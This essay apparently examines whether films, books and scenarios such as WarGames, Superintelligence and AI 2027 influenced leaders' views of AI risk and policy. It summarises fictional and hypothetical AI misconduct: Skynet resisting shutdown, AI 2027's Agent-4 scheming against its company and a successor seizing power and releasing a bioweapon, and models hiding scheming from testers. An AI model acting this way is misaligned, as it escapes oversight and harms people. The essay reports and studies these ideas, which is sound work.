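# How books, films and interviews shape leaders' views of AI risk

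## The popular works and what counts as influence

Accounts of how a politician or an executive came to worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often feature a film, a book or an interview. A president watches a thriller about a rogue AI and signs an order on AI safety within months; a vice-president reads an online story in which humans lose control of the world; a billionaire recommends a philosopher's book and gives money to the field. Journalists and campaigners tend to say that the work caused the worry, and sometimes the policy too. Sceptics answer that the work had little effect, or that it did harm because a warning that resembles a film plot is easy to laugh off.

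The leaders in these accounts are elected officials, their senior advisers and the heads of AI companies. The popular works are films, novels, general-audience books, widely read scenarios and media interviews, as opposed to briefings and technical papers.

Most of the written works focus on superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Definitions vary slightly. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the best-known book on the subject, defines it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in "virtually all areas", while *AI 2027* defines it as one that beats the best human at every cognitive task. The difference matters little, because under either definition the system could out-plan the people in charge of it and would be better than they are at AI research, so it could design its own successor.

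Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is pursuing goals they did not intend. A chatbot that gives bad advice does not qualify, since its makers can withdraw it. Films and newspapers usually call the uncontrolled system a "rogue AI". AI catastrophic risk is the broader possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A terrorist could cause such a catastrophe without a rogue AI, by using an obedient one to design a virus. Leaders also worry about cloned voices, false images and fraud, which do not require superintelligence. A good deal of confusion about influence comes from treating worry about one of these things as worry about another.

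### Three films

In *The Terminator* (1984), the United States puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its nuclear defences. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. It then sends robots after the survivors, including one that travels back in time to kill the mother of the future resistance leader. Skynet is dangerous because it has a will of its own, sees every human as a threat and already controls the missiles.

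The machine in *WarGames*, from the year before, is quite different. After a surprise drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, engineers put a computer called WOPR in charge of the silos. A teenage hacker who thinks it belongs to a games company asks it to play Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR bears no malice, but it cannot tell a simulation from the real thing, so it keeps playing to win and starts to work out the launch codes by brute force. The boy and the machine's designer stop it by making it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

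The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is "the Entity", which began as a cyberweapon for sabotaging a Russian submarine. It becomes sentient, tricks the crew into torpedoing their own vessel and disappears into the world's computer networks, where it can reach intelligence and financial systems. It also breaks into the heroes' communications and impersonates one of them. For much of the film, the great powers compete for a key to the Entity because each hopes to control it.

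### Two books and a scenario

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. His argument for expecting a bad outcome rests on two theses, which Brundage explains carefully because readers so often misunderstand them. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent as clever as Einstein could, oddly but without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Greater intelligence therefore does not bring decent goals with it. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some sub-goals help with almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring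 resources.

Together, these ideas imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal has reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even if nobody gave it a hostile instruction. A well-meant instruction may not help either. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, suggested that an AI told to keep humans "safe and happy" might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

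For the danger to reach global scale in the way Bostrom describes, one AI project must also pull far ahead of all the others, and critics have objected most to this step. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation comes from many places at once, so no single project could plausibly outpace the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought that growing complexity might stall AI progress somewhere near the human level. Brundage reports both objections but still judges that Bostrom has shown the possibility to be worth serious research. That seems fair, because the two theses can hold even if no project pulls far ahead. Ten years later Bengio recommended *AI 2027*, saying that writing of its type "can help notice important questions".

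*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a dated, step-by-step story of how AI might develop. It was written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The year in the title was the one they considered most likely at the time of publication, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They added this clarification to the page in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

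The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research with a series of AI "agents". China steals one of them, and the race tightens. OpenBrain trains the agents by rewarding success at hard tasks, but outside a narrow range it cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. By the fourth model, Agent-4, this training has produced a system that likes succeeding at tasks, treats the company's rules as an annoyance and schemes to shape its successor to its own ends. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this but no proof.

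AI 2027 has two endings. In the race ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and its successor gains power by giving excellent advice, lobbying well and winning the trust of ministers and generals. It releases a biological weapon only once it has enough robots. In the slowdown ending, the United States brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, and a small committee holds power over the superintelligence. Most officials in the scenario underestimate the pace of progress, partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction".

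Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, are blunter. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), is their thesis. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts it more mildly, describing loss of control as the default outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason is that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Nobody writes the behaviour line by line; it emerges from adjusting billions of numbers, so when it goes wrong there is no line of code to correct. In the book's first part, they predict AIs that "will not hate us" but will have strange preferences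 and pursue them until humanity is extinct.

They do not specify how the AI would win. In Good Morning America's *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025), Soares compared the contest to a professional football team playing a high-school side, where the result is known in advance even though the plays are not. Both want a complete halt to the development of superintelligence.

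The works differ on what to fear. Skynet is an enemy, and the time to act is when it becomes self-aware. The AI of *AI 2027* is a valued colleague until very late, and by the time it attacks, humans can no longer stop it. *WarGames* is the film closest to the books, since WOPR does roughly what someone asked it to do. A leader could come away from one of these works worried about hostile machines and from another worried about obliging ones, and those worries call for different policies.

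### Four claims in one sentence

"The film influenced the president" sounds like a single claim. It contains four:

1. Contact: the president saw the film.
2. Belief: seeing it changed something that the president believed.
3. Action: because of that change, the president did something that he or she would not otherwise have done.
4. Fit: what the president did suits the real danger.

None of these claims follows from the ones before it. People watch films and forget them, or change their minds and do nothing about it. According to Axios' *First look*, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, which establishes contact but none of the later claims. Belief should be defined broadly, because a work may teach a leader nothing new about AI and still persuade him or her that the matter is urgent. Fit differs from the other claims because it depends on what the danger really is. Two historians could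 agree about everything the president saw, thought and signed, and still disagree about whether the film did any good.

The evidence for belief and action is nearly always testimony. The strongest is what the leader said at the time, in a speech, an interview or a note, because only the leader has direct access to the belief and hindsight can't alter a dated statement. Even so, a politician may mention a famous film only because voters know it. An aide's account is the next strongest. An aide who was in the room can vouch for contact and for what the leader said afterwards, but has to guess at the belief and usually wants the boss to look alert. A later recollection is weaker, even the leader's own, since people who have spent years on a subject like to have a story of how it began. A journalist's inference is the weakest, and often rests only on the dates of the film and the signature. This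 order is a rule of thumb, and a recollection supported by a diary is better evidence than an aide's joke.

Even the best of this testimony mostly describes what the leader thought afterwards. Counterfactual influence, which is what matters, is the difference between what the leader thought or did and what they would have thought or done without the source. Nobody can observe that directly, and the nearest substitute is a record of what the leader thought before. Each kind of testimony is unreliable without such a record. A leader may sincerely describe alarm that they had already felt for years. An aide who joined the staff recently doesn't know what the leader thought earlier. People tend to exaggerate how little they knew beforehand, and the journalist's two dates fit just as well with a leader who was going to sign anyway. The White House aide Bruce Reed, who watched *Dead Reckoning*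 with President Biden, began his account with the words "If he hadn't already been concerned", and Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, describe months of meetings on AI before the order.

It is also easy to overstate a book's influence, because the worry may come first. A leader who reads Bostrom's book has probably already begun to wonder about superintelligence. Any comparison with a leader's earlier statements also has to concern the same worry, because an old speech about fake images is little evidence of whether the speaker feared loss of control.

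An invented case shows the difference between seeing a work, changing a belief because of it and acting on that change. On a long flight, an energy minister watches a film in which a spiteful AI seizes a country's power grid. Two weeks later she orders every grid operator to keep manual switches, and a newspaper reports that the film moved her to act. The aide who sat next to her confirms that she watched it. Her speeches from the spring already warn that software could bring down the grid, but in a note written on landing she adds that the software might resist a shutdown. The film therefore changed her beliefs, though less than the headline suggests. A draft of the order in her department's files, written before the flight, already includes the switches as a defence against hackers. The only later addition is a clause requiring that no software be able to override them, so the film's effect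 on her action was limited to that clause.

Whether the clause fits the danger depends on which work describes the danger correctly. Operators facing a machine like WOPR need a switch that software cannot override. Such a switch would do little against the AI in *AI 2027*, because nobody would want to use it until it was too late.

People who have thought about the real cases hold five competing views:

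- Films give leaders useful questions to put to the people who can answer them.
- Books and written scenarios change leaders' minds, because they contain an argument that a reader can follow and test.
- A well-known speaker matters more than any story, since leaders judge a warning by the person who gives it.
- Science fiction discredits or distorts the warning, so that leaders dismiss the danger or prepare for the wrong one.
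- The influence is overstated, because the leaders were worried already or would have acted in any case.

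## The view that films prompt leaders to ask useful questions

A leader can learn something useful from an inaccurate film by asking an expert whether its plot could happen. The film only prompts the question, so the accuracy of what the leader learns depends on the expert. If the plot is nonsense, the expert explains why, and the leader has lost a few minutes. If part of it is true, the leader hears about a danger that officials might otherwise have taken years to bring to the top of the government. On this view, a film can be useful without persuading anyone, so experiments on whether films change viewers' beliefs can't settle whether they help leaders in this way.

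David Kirby, who has studied the scientists who advise film-makers, calls this "The WarGames Effect". In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Kirby compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future, who shows Scrooge a frightening future that he can still prevent. Many of these scientists intend the effect. Advisers on the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroid strikes seriously.

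### Reagan's question to General Vessey

The effect is named after a case that the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. On 4 June 1983, the day after *WarGames* opened, President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David. The following Wednesday he met cabinet secretaries, military advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. At one point he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail, while some of the legislators raised their eyebrows or hid smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the most senior officer in the American armed forces, "Could something like this really happen?"

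Vessey promised to look into it. His staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defence who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. A week later Vessey told Reagan, "the problem is much worse than you think." After memos, working groups and studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, or NSDD-145, on the security of telecommunications and computers on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after asking his question.

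### What the directive ordered, and what Congress took back

Most of the directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), sets out who is in charge. It created a steering group under the president's national security adviser and, below that, a committee of agencies chaired by Latham. The defence secretary was to carry out the policy. The director of the NSA became "National Manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and to approve all standards and equipment for securing them. Agencies had to secure every system that held classified information, and to protect other sensitive systems in proportion to the threat. Private companies had no such duty, and the government was only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist them. The text does not support Kaplan's description of the NSA's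 powers as reaching every business and personal computer in the country.

The directive's reach alarmed Congress. American law barred the NSA from spying on Americans. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill of that name, quotes Representative Jack Brooks of Texas complaining that the agency had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything." The dispute grew in October 1986, when the national security adviser, John Poindexter, used the directive to issue a policy that created a category of "sensitive but unclassified" federal information. His successor withdrew the policy five months later, after negotiations with the House committees.

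Kaplan credits Brooks with the law that followed, though Representative Dan Glickman introduced the bill. Reagan signed the U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) in January 1988. Under the act, the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body, took over security standards for federal computers that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The NSA kept an advisory role, and the law did not cover classified systems or most military ones. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush rescinded what remained of NSDD-145. Its replacement, the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), limited the NSA's role to national security systems.

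Reagan's question therefore preceded a real policy, but the NSA's authority over civilian computers lasted little more than three years, and the computers did not become much safer in that time. According to the House committee's report, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies in 1985 and judged all of them vulnerable. Two years later it examined nine systems under development and found that none of the agencies had treated security as a design requirement. *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) suggests that Washington may have missed an opportunity in the 1980s. According to Kaplan, computer security then disappeared from high-level politics, and when real intrusions revived the subject under President Clinton, senior officials who had never heard of NSDD-145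 were shocked.

The directive also addressed only part of the danger. The plan was to start with computers connected to telecommunications lines, which is how the boy in the film gets in. Yet the American Bar Association and the inspector general of the health department both told Congress that the people who defrauded computer systems were often insiders, who didn't need to dial in. Training and internal controls were more useful against insiders, and the 1987 Act, not the directive, made training compulsory. The directive was better suited to countering foreign spies, who worried Latham more.

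### Why the answer took only a week

Vessey could answer quickly because specialists had understood the problem for sixteen years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, presented a paper on the risks of computer networks. The Pentagon was about to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ware argued that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could break in and move from open files to secret ones. The deputy director of the Pentagon's research agency took the paper to the project's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts. Roberts begged the deputy director not to impose a security requirement, saying it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane must carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

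In 1980 Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who were writing *WarGames*, doubted that a boy could really break into a military computer by telephone. Lasker lived near RAND and rang its press office, which sent the pair to Ware, who happened to have helped design the software at NORAD, the air-defence command that the film's hero breaks into. Ware told them that the machine was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at the weekend, and anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

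Latham had worked at the NSA and knew that it had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications. He could reason from this that both countries could some day do the same to the United States, without having to make a forecast or settle a dispute among experts. And since the question came from the president, somebody had to answer it, whereas Ware's paper had reached the deputy head of one research agency, who could be talked out of acting on it.

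This episode is the best evidence that films prompt leaders to ask useful questions. For years, a department ignored a correct warning sent through official channels. Then the president learned of the problem from a film and raised it with the same department. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, concludes that a Hollywood film was a more effective way to raise the issue.

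The same case also raises a difficulty for the argument, which relies on an expert to check the film. The check is most useful if the expert has no connection with the film. Kaplan (2016) reports in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that Latham and Ware were old friends. Ware had assured the screenwriters that the plot was plausible, and then a friend of Ware's assured the president. They were right, but Reagan could not have learned from this answer whether people outside their circle agreed.

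Latham also had a stake in the remedy. The directive made him chairman of the new committee and gave his former agency, the NSA, a great deal of power. The NSA was an odd choice to protect computers, since Kaplan reports that its managers were reluctant to repair weaknesses they could exploit in other countries' machines. Reagan got a true answer about the danger, but the remedy suited the people who had answered him. A film cannot protect a leader from self-interested advice. Congress provided that protection in this case, after three years of hearings and drafting.

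### Would the policy have come anyway?

Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who watched the film with the Reagans, confirms the screening and says the president later brought the film up with members of Congress. He remembers Nancy Reagan being the first to ask, as soon as the film ended, whether it could really happen. Historians depend mainly on Kaplan for the exchange with Vessey, which matters most. Kaplan cites interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. The many retellings add little. For example, *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* (Rogoway, 2019) takes the story from Kaplan. MEL Magazine quotes Kaplan's book at length and then states that the directive's committee never formed, although Latham testified to Congress as its chairman in 1985.

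It is unclear what Reagan was asking. Kaplan takes "something like this" to mean a break-in to the country's most sensitive computers. Weinberg remembers the film as being about a computer malfunction that nearly starts a nuclear war, and thinks it strengthened Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. Both the break-in and the malfunction happen in *WarGames*, and the meeting was about nuclear arms. If Reagan had the malfunction in mind, his officials answered a related question to which they already had an answer.

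An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note of 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan put his question to Vessey, and worked from a draft prepared by the NSA. That draft already contains the steering group, the committee and the broad powers for the NSA's director. Officials therefore spent most of the fifteen months revising and negotiating a plan that existed by the end of the first summer.

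The note does not refer to the film. It describes the work as the revision of an existing policy, and that policy predated the Carter administration. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a Ford administration order that already had the NSA helping to protect private networks from Soviet interception. A rival account of NSDD-145's origin appears in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC. It quotes an internal memo in which an assistant to the NSA's director wrote that "NSA engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration.

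However, the CIA official says that the draft's inclusion of computers "significantly changes the scope" of Carter's directive, and Vessey had just discussed computers with the president. The two accounts could both be true, since an agency that wants new powers has good reason to propose them shortly after the president has shown an interest. The dates alone do not show that the film caused the whole directive.

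The government would probably have revised Carter's policy and paid some attention to hackers even without *WarGames*. That same summer, the FBI caught the 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and a House subcommittee held hearings on computer security before the end of the year. The film probably brought the subject to the president sooner than anything else would have, and it may have helped those who wanted the new directive to cover computers, but no document released so far shows that it did more.

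Reagan was also an unusual president to draw lessons from. He was a former actor who watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, and *WarGames* reached him because Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans. Kaplan mentions that Vessey had "grown accustomed to such queries", but nobody seems to have counted them. If Reagan often asked his generals about things he had seen or read, then *WarGames* is the one success that people remember, and any judgment of whether films prompt useful questions should also take his other queries into account.

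### A television film, a novel and a pandemic thriller

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is the precedent people most often cite alongside *WarGames*. Reagan saw it before its broadcast and wrote in his diary on 10 October 1983 that it had left him "greatly depressed". Five weeks later he wrote about a sobering briefing on the plans for nuclear war. Donaghy's *The Second Cold War* quotes his later description of the briefing as a scenario that could lead to "the end of civilization as we knew it".

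The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* shows that Reagan had feared nuclear weapons for years before he saw *The Day After*, and had received his first full briefing on the war plans in February 1982. His diary entry about the film is excellent evidence of how he felt, since he wrote it at the time, but it does not record that he asked anyone any questions. He concluded in it that the country must keep its deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

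President Clinton's reading of *The Cobra Event* is much closer to the *WarGames* pattern. In Richard Preston's 1997 novel, a lone terrorist attacks New York with an engineered virus. The *New York Times* reported in August 1998 that the book had alarmed Clinton enough that he had intelligence experts assess its credibility. By then he had met a group of outside scientists and announced a civilian stockpile of medicines and vaccines. But Clinton had already signed a counter-terrorism directive that covered biological weapons in June 1995, three months after a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground. The novel therefore did not introduce him to the subject, though it may have sharpened his questions about engineered viruses.

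Matt Hancock, the British health secretary during the Covid-19 pandemic, said in a radio interview in February 2021 that he had learned from *Contagion*, a 2011 thriller about a deadly virus, that the worst row over a vaccine comes after its approval, when people argue about who should have it first. He had therefore insisted on ordering enough for every adult and had asked early for advice on whom to vaccinate first. He added that the film was not his main source of advice.

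The dates fit Hancock's account, since the government's vaccine committee published its first advice on priority groups in June 2020, about six months before the first injections. However, giving such advice is the committee's job, and it had done the same in the 2009 flu pandemic. Hancock was also speaking when the vaccine programme was going well, so he had a reason to want credit for it. If the film influenced any of this, it was most likely the timing of the request. As with *WarGames*, the realism of *Contagion* came from specialists. The virologist Ian Lipkin advised on the film and, according to Kirby, wanted to wake people up.

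### Asking the same question about superintelligence

If a president watched a film about a rogue AI, as Biden did in 2023, and asked a general whether it could really happen, the general could not answer as Vessey did. Latham knew that outsiders could break into a government's communications because the NSA was doing it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no official can point to one that has escaped human control. An answer would have to rest on forecasts and on arguments such as Bostrom's, and capable people disagree about both. Within a week, an honest adviser could say that loss of control is possible and explain why specialists differ widely on how likely it is. That answer would be useful, but much harder to turn into a directive than Vessey's "worse than you think".

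The choice of adviser would also matter more. In 1983 most of the people who understood the problem worked for the government or advised it, and they broadly agreed. Today the companies that build advanced AI hold much of the knowledge about it, and their executives have a larger stake in the answer than Latham had. The staff might also quietly replace the question with an easier one, about faked voices or stolen passwords, and report back on that.

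Some narrower questions do have quick answers. Can today's best models break into government networks? Have any of them, in tests, tried to deceive the testers or avoid a shutdown? If a company lost control of a model, who in the government would find out, and how soon? Officials can run the tests or demand the companies' results, and they may find that nobody is responsible for detecting a loss of control. A bad answer to any of these questions would justify immediate action, but a good one would be less informative than it sounds, because a model that schemed like the one in *AI 2027* might hide it from the testers. The president would know by the following Wednesday how present systems behave, but would still have to decide how much to prepare for later ones that nobody can test yet.

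## The view that books and written scenarios change leaders' minds

Some people think books and written scenarios can change leaders' minds in ways films cannot, because the case for worrying about superintelligence rests on argument. *The Terminator* doesn't explain why a computer network would try to preserve itself, so skeptical viewers have no reasoning to assess. Someone reading *Superintelligence* can identify the step that seems wrong, as Hanson and Bengio did, and still accept the rest.

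A book also gives its readers a vocabulary. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that people tend "to assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché", and that they felt obliged to talk about films when machine intelligence came up. A reader who has learned Bostrom's term "control problem", meaning the difficulty of making a superintelligence act only as people intend, can discuss the subject without mentioning robots. Leaders can also consult a book's author. Nate Soares has advised a congressman on a bill, whereas the writers of *WarGames* had to ask Willis Ware whether their plot was possible.

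This view is open to doubt because readers of such books have often begun to worry already, and those who are convinced that AI is dangerous may still disagree about what to do. One may conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, and another that he should build it first.

### Bostrom's readers in the technology industry

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes *Superintelligence* as a "dense meditation" that nevertheless became a *New York Times* best-seller. Its most famous early reader was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted that the book was worth reading and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence",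 but thought this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

The tweets show that Musk knew of Bostrom's book, but he was worried about AI before he wrote them. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, he had already invested in Vicarious, a company that aimed to build software with human-level vision, language and motor control. In June 2014, before the book came out, he told the television channel CNBC that he made such investments to keep an eye on AI because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome, and he mentioned that there had been films about this, such as *The Terminator*. He was citing Bostrom two months later. The book seems to have given him a better explanation of a fear he already had, and may have strengthened that fear.

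Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, left much better evidence of what he took from the book. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Bostrom's book the best thing he has seen on the topic. He also restates Bostrom's mechanism, writing that the machine need not be "the inherently evil sci-fi version" to be dangerous. Most goals could make use of resources that humans are using, he argues, so a system pursuing one of them might wipe people out without caring about them either way. He compares this to washing our hands, which we do without wishing the bacteria any harm. He expects survival to be a useful sub-goal for many programs even if nobody asks for it, a loose version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

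Altman's post shows that a future head of an AI company understood the argument and had not only absorbed the alarm. Nobody can show as much for a film. However, Altman does not say that Bostrom changed his mind, and some of his reasons are his own, such as his memory from Stanford's AI laboratory of programs that met their targets in ways nobody had predicted.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is a weaker case. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reports his answer, in a public Reddit session in January 2015, to a question about how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates put himself "in the camp that is concerned". He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

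Gates did not mention Bostrom. The Fiscal Times' *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines* (2015) connected the two by tracing Musk's concerns to Bostrom's work, but this is a journalist's inference and overstates the book's influence on Musk. Gates did publicly recommend *Superintelligence* two months later, and in a 2023 essay he listed it among three books that had shaped his thinking about AI. The essay is a leader's own account of being influenced by the book, although he wrote it eight years after the event.

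### From concern to building

The three men went on to do very different things, most of which had little to do with caution. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. This action best fits Bostrom's argument that people should solve the control problem before anyone needs the solution. Gates did nothing comparable at the time. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reports that a week before the Reddit session he had told an interviewer he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

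In the second part of his post, Altman called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI, hoping this would slow down reckless developers and speed up responsible ones. But in a May email to Musk, later made public through their lawsuit, he wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In December 2015 he and Musk announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, with themselves as co-chairs.

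OpenAI's founders presented it as an answer to the danger. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman saying that AI should be "freely available to everyone", as opposed to one entity with a million times the power of a human being. This responds to the fear in Bostrom's book that one project will pull far ahead of all the others. If many people have powerful AI, no tyrant or company can dominate the rest. But Bostrom's main worry was that whoever built a superintelligence would fail to control it, and giving more people the means to build one does not help with that.

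Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, made this objection within a week of the announcement. His Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) contains a parable about an atomic bomb that any household can build, but that destroys the hemisphere if assembled slightly wrong. The world's elites celebrate the end of the nuclear monopoly and send everybody the instructions, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Bostrom himself warned in a 2017 paper that openness could make competition between AI projects fiercer and tempt them to take greater risks.

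Founding OpenAI in response to *Superintelligence* required several premises that Bostrom did not supply. Musk and Altman had to believe that nobody could stop the technology, that it therefore mattered most who built it, and that they were the right people to do so. These ideas would have come easily to two men who had made their fortunes in technology. A civil servant who read the same book might have proposed a licensing law. Readers learned from the book how large the stakes were, and they chose the remedy closest to their own work.

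The book does not seem to have convinced Altman or Musk that worrying about superintelligence was a reason to leave it alone. Altman's concern was sincere enough to last. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, quotes him saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that this is unacceptable. By then he had spent more than a decade building the technology. Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in AI research in 2023 and founded a rival laboratory, xAI, the same year.

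OpenAI's founders gave a shared fear of superintelligence as one of their reasons for starting it, and Bostrom's book had given that fear its most respectable form. It would be too strong to say the book caused OpenAI, because Musk was investing in AI before he read it, Google already owned the laboratory DeepMind, and Altman had been interested in AI since university. If the book was even slightly responsible, it probably had a larger effect through OpenAI than *WarGames* had through NSDD-145. Whether that effect was good depends on whether people are safer with OpenAI in the race than they would have been with Google ahead alone, and people who fully accept Bostrom's argument disagree about that.

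### The endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tried to keep readers from concluding that they should build superintelligence more responsibly than their competitors. They argue that it would kill everyone no matter who built it. They also state their remedy plainly, which makes it easier to see how much of it a given reader accepted.

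Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* reproduces statements collected before the book's publication in September 2025 from people who had read advance copies. The best known is Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who called the book "a clearly written and compelling account" of the risks and recommended it. The others had worked on national security. Jon Wolfsthal had advised a president on it, Fiona Hill and R.P. Eddy had been directors at the National Security Council, and Suzanne Spaulding had been an under-secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Emma Sky had advised the American commander in Iraq, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan had been the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

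Praise on book jackets is normally worthless as evidence, because readers don't learn how many people declined to give it. For this book, however, the blog Bayesian Investor quotes someone from the book's side as saying that they had approached only about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a remarkably high rate of praise for a book with such a title. But the promoters picked the seven, presumably with some idea of who would be receptive, and nobody recorded what the six who gave statements had thought about AI before reading the book.

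The statements are also weaker than what Yudkowsky and Soares assert. Wolfsthal comes closest, crediting them with a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Spaulding writes that the issue demands attention, which is compatible with rejecting their thesis. Eddy wants guardrails, and none of them explicitly asks for a complete halt.

Shanahan's statement is the most useful of the set because it gives his own view of the risk as well as his opinion of the book. After reading the book, he is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but allows that this "may reflect a failure of imagination". He still thinks the government should prepare, recommending prudent steps against the worst outcomes and serious consideration of the book's proposals. A warning can matter without completely convincing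 an official, and officials often prepare for things they consider unlikely. Bayesian Investor took a similar position before reading the book, calling the title overconfident but expecting the book to come closer than most other sources to proposing the right policies.

All six had left the posts that Soares lists, so they could endorse the book but not act on it themselves. Bayesian Investor notes that on 25 June 2025, nearly three months before the book was published, some elected officials began to say that AI might take over the world. Soares, who has been speaking to elected officials since mid-2023, describes a dinner at which guests "concerned about AI" raised the possibility that terrorists might use it. A serving politician replied that his own fears were much more urgent. He worried about AIs that improve themselves until they wipe out humanity, and he thought that someone might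 create them within three years. Soares tells the story to show that officials are open to the book's message. The story supports that, but this politician had formed his fears without the book.

### Brad Sherman's book and Brad Sherman's bill

The book's most visible moment in Congress came when Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, held up a copy at a hearing. He said that the AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised, recommended the book, and said that the title told it all. Campaigners were delighted, and one called this a clear success for the book as an object that someone in power could hold and point to.

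Then somebody found a 2007 speech in which Sherman called engineered intelligence, whether it came from computer engineers or biologists, "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". Experts had told the House Science Committee that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, or around 2032. Sherman expected intelligent computers to help create still more intelligent ones, in a feedback loop. He did not know whether the result would be the murderous HAL of *2001: A Space Odyssey* or the earnest android Data of *Star Trek*. To the objection that a malevolent computer would be harmless as long as it stayed in a box, he replied that some people would sell hands to the devil in return for a good stock tip.

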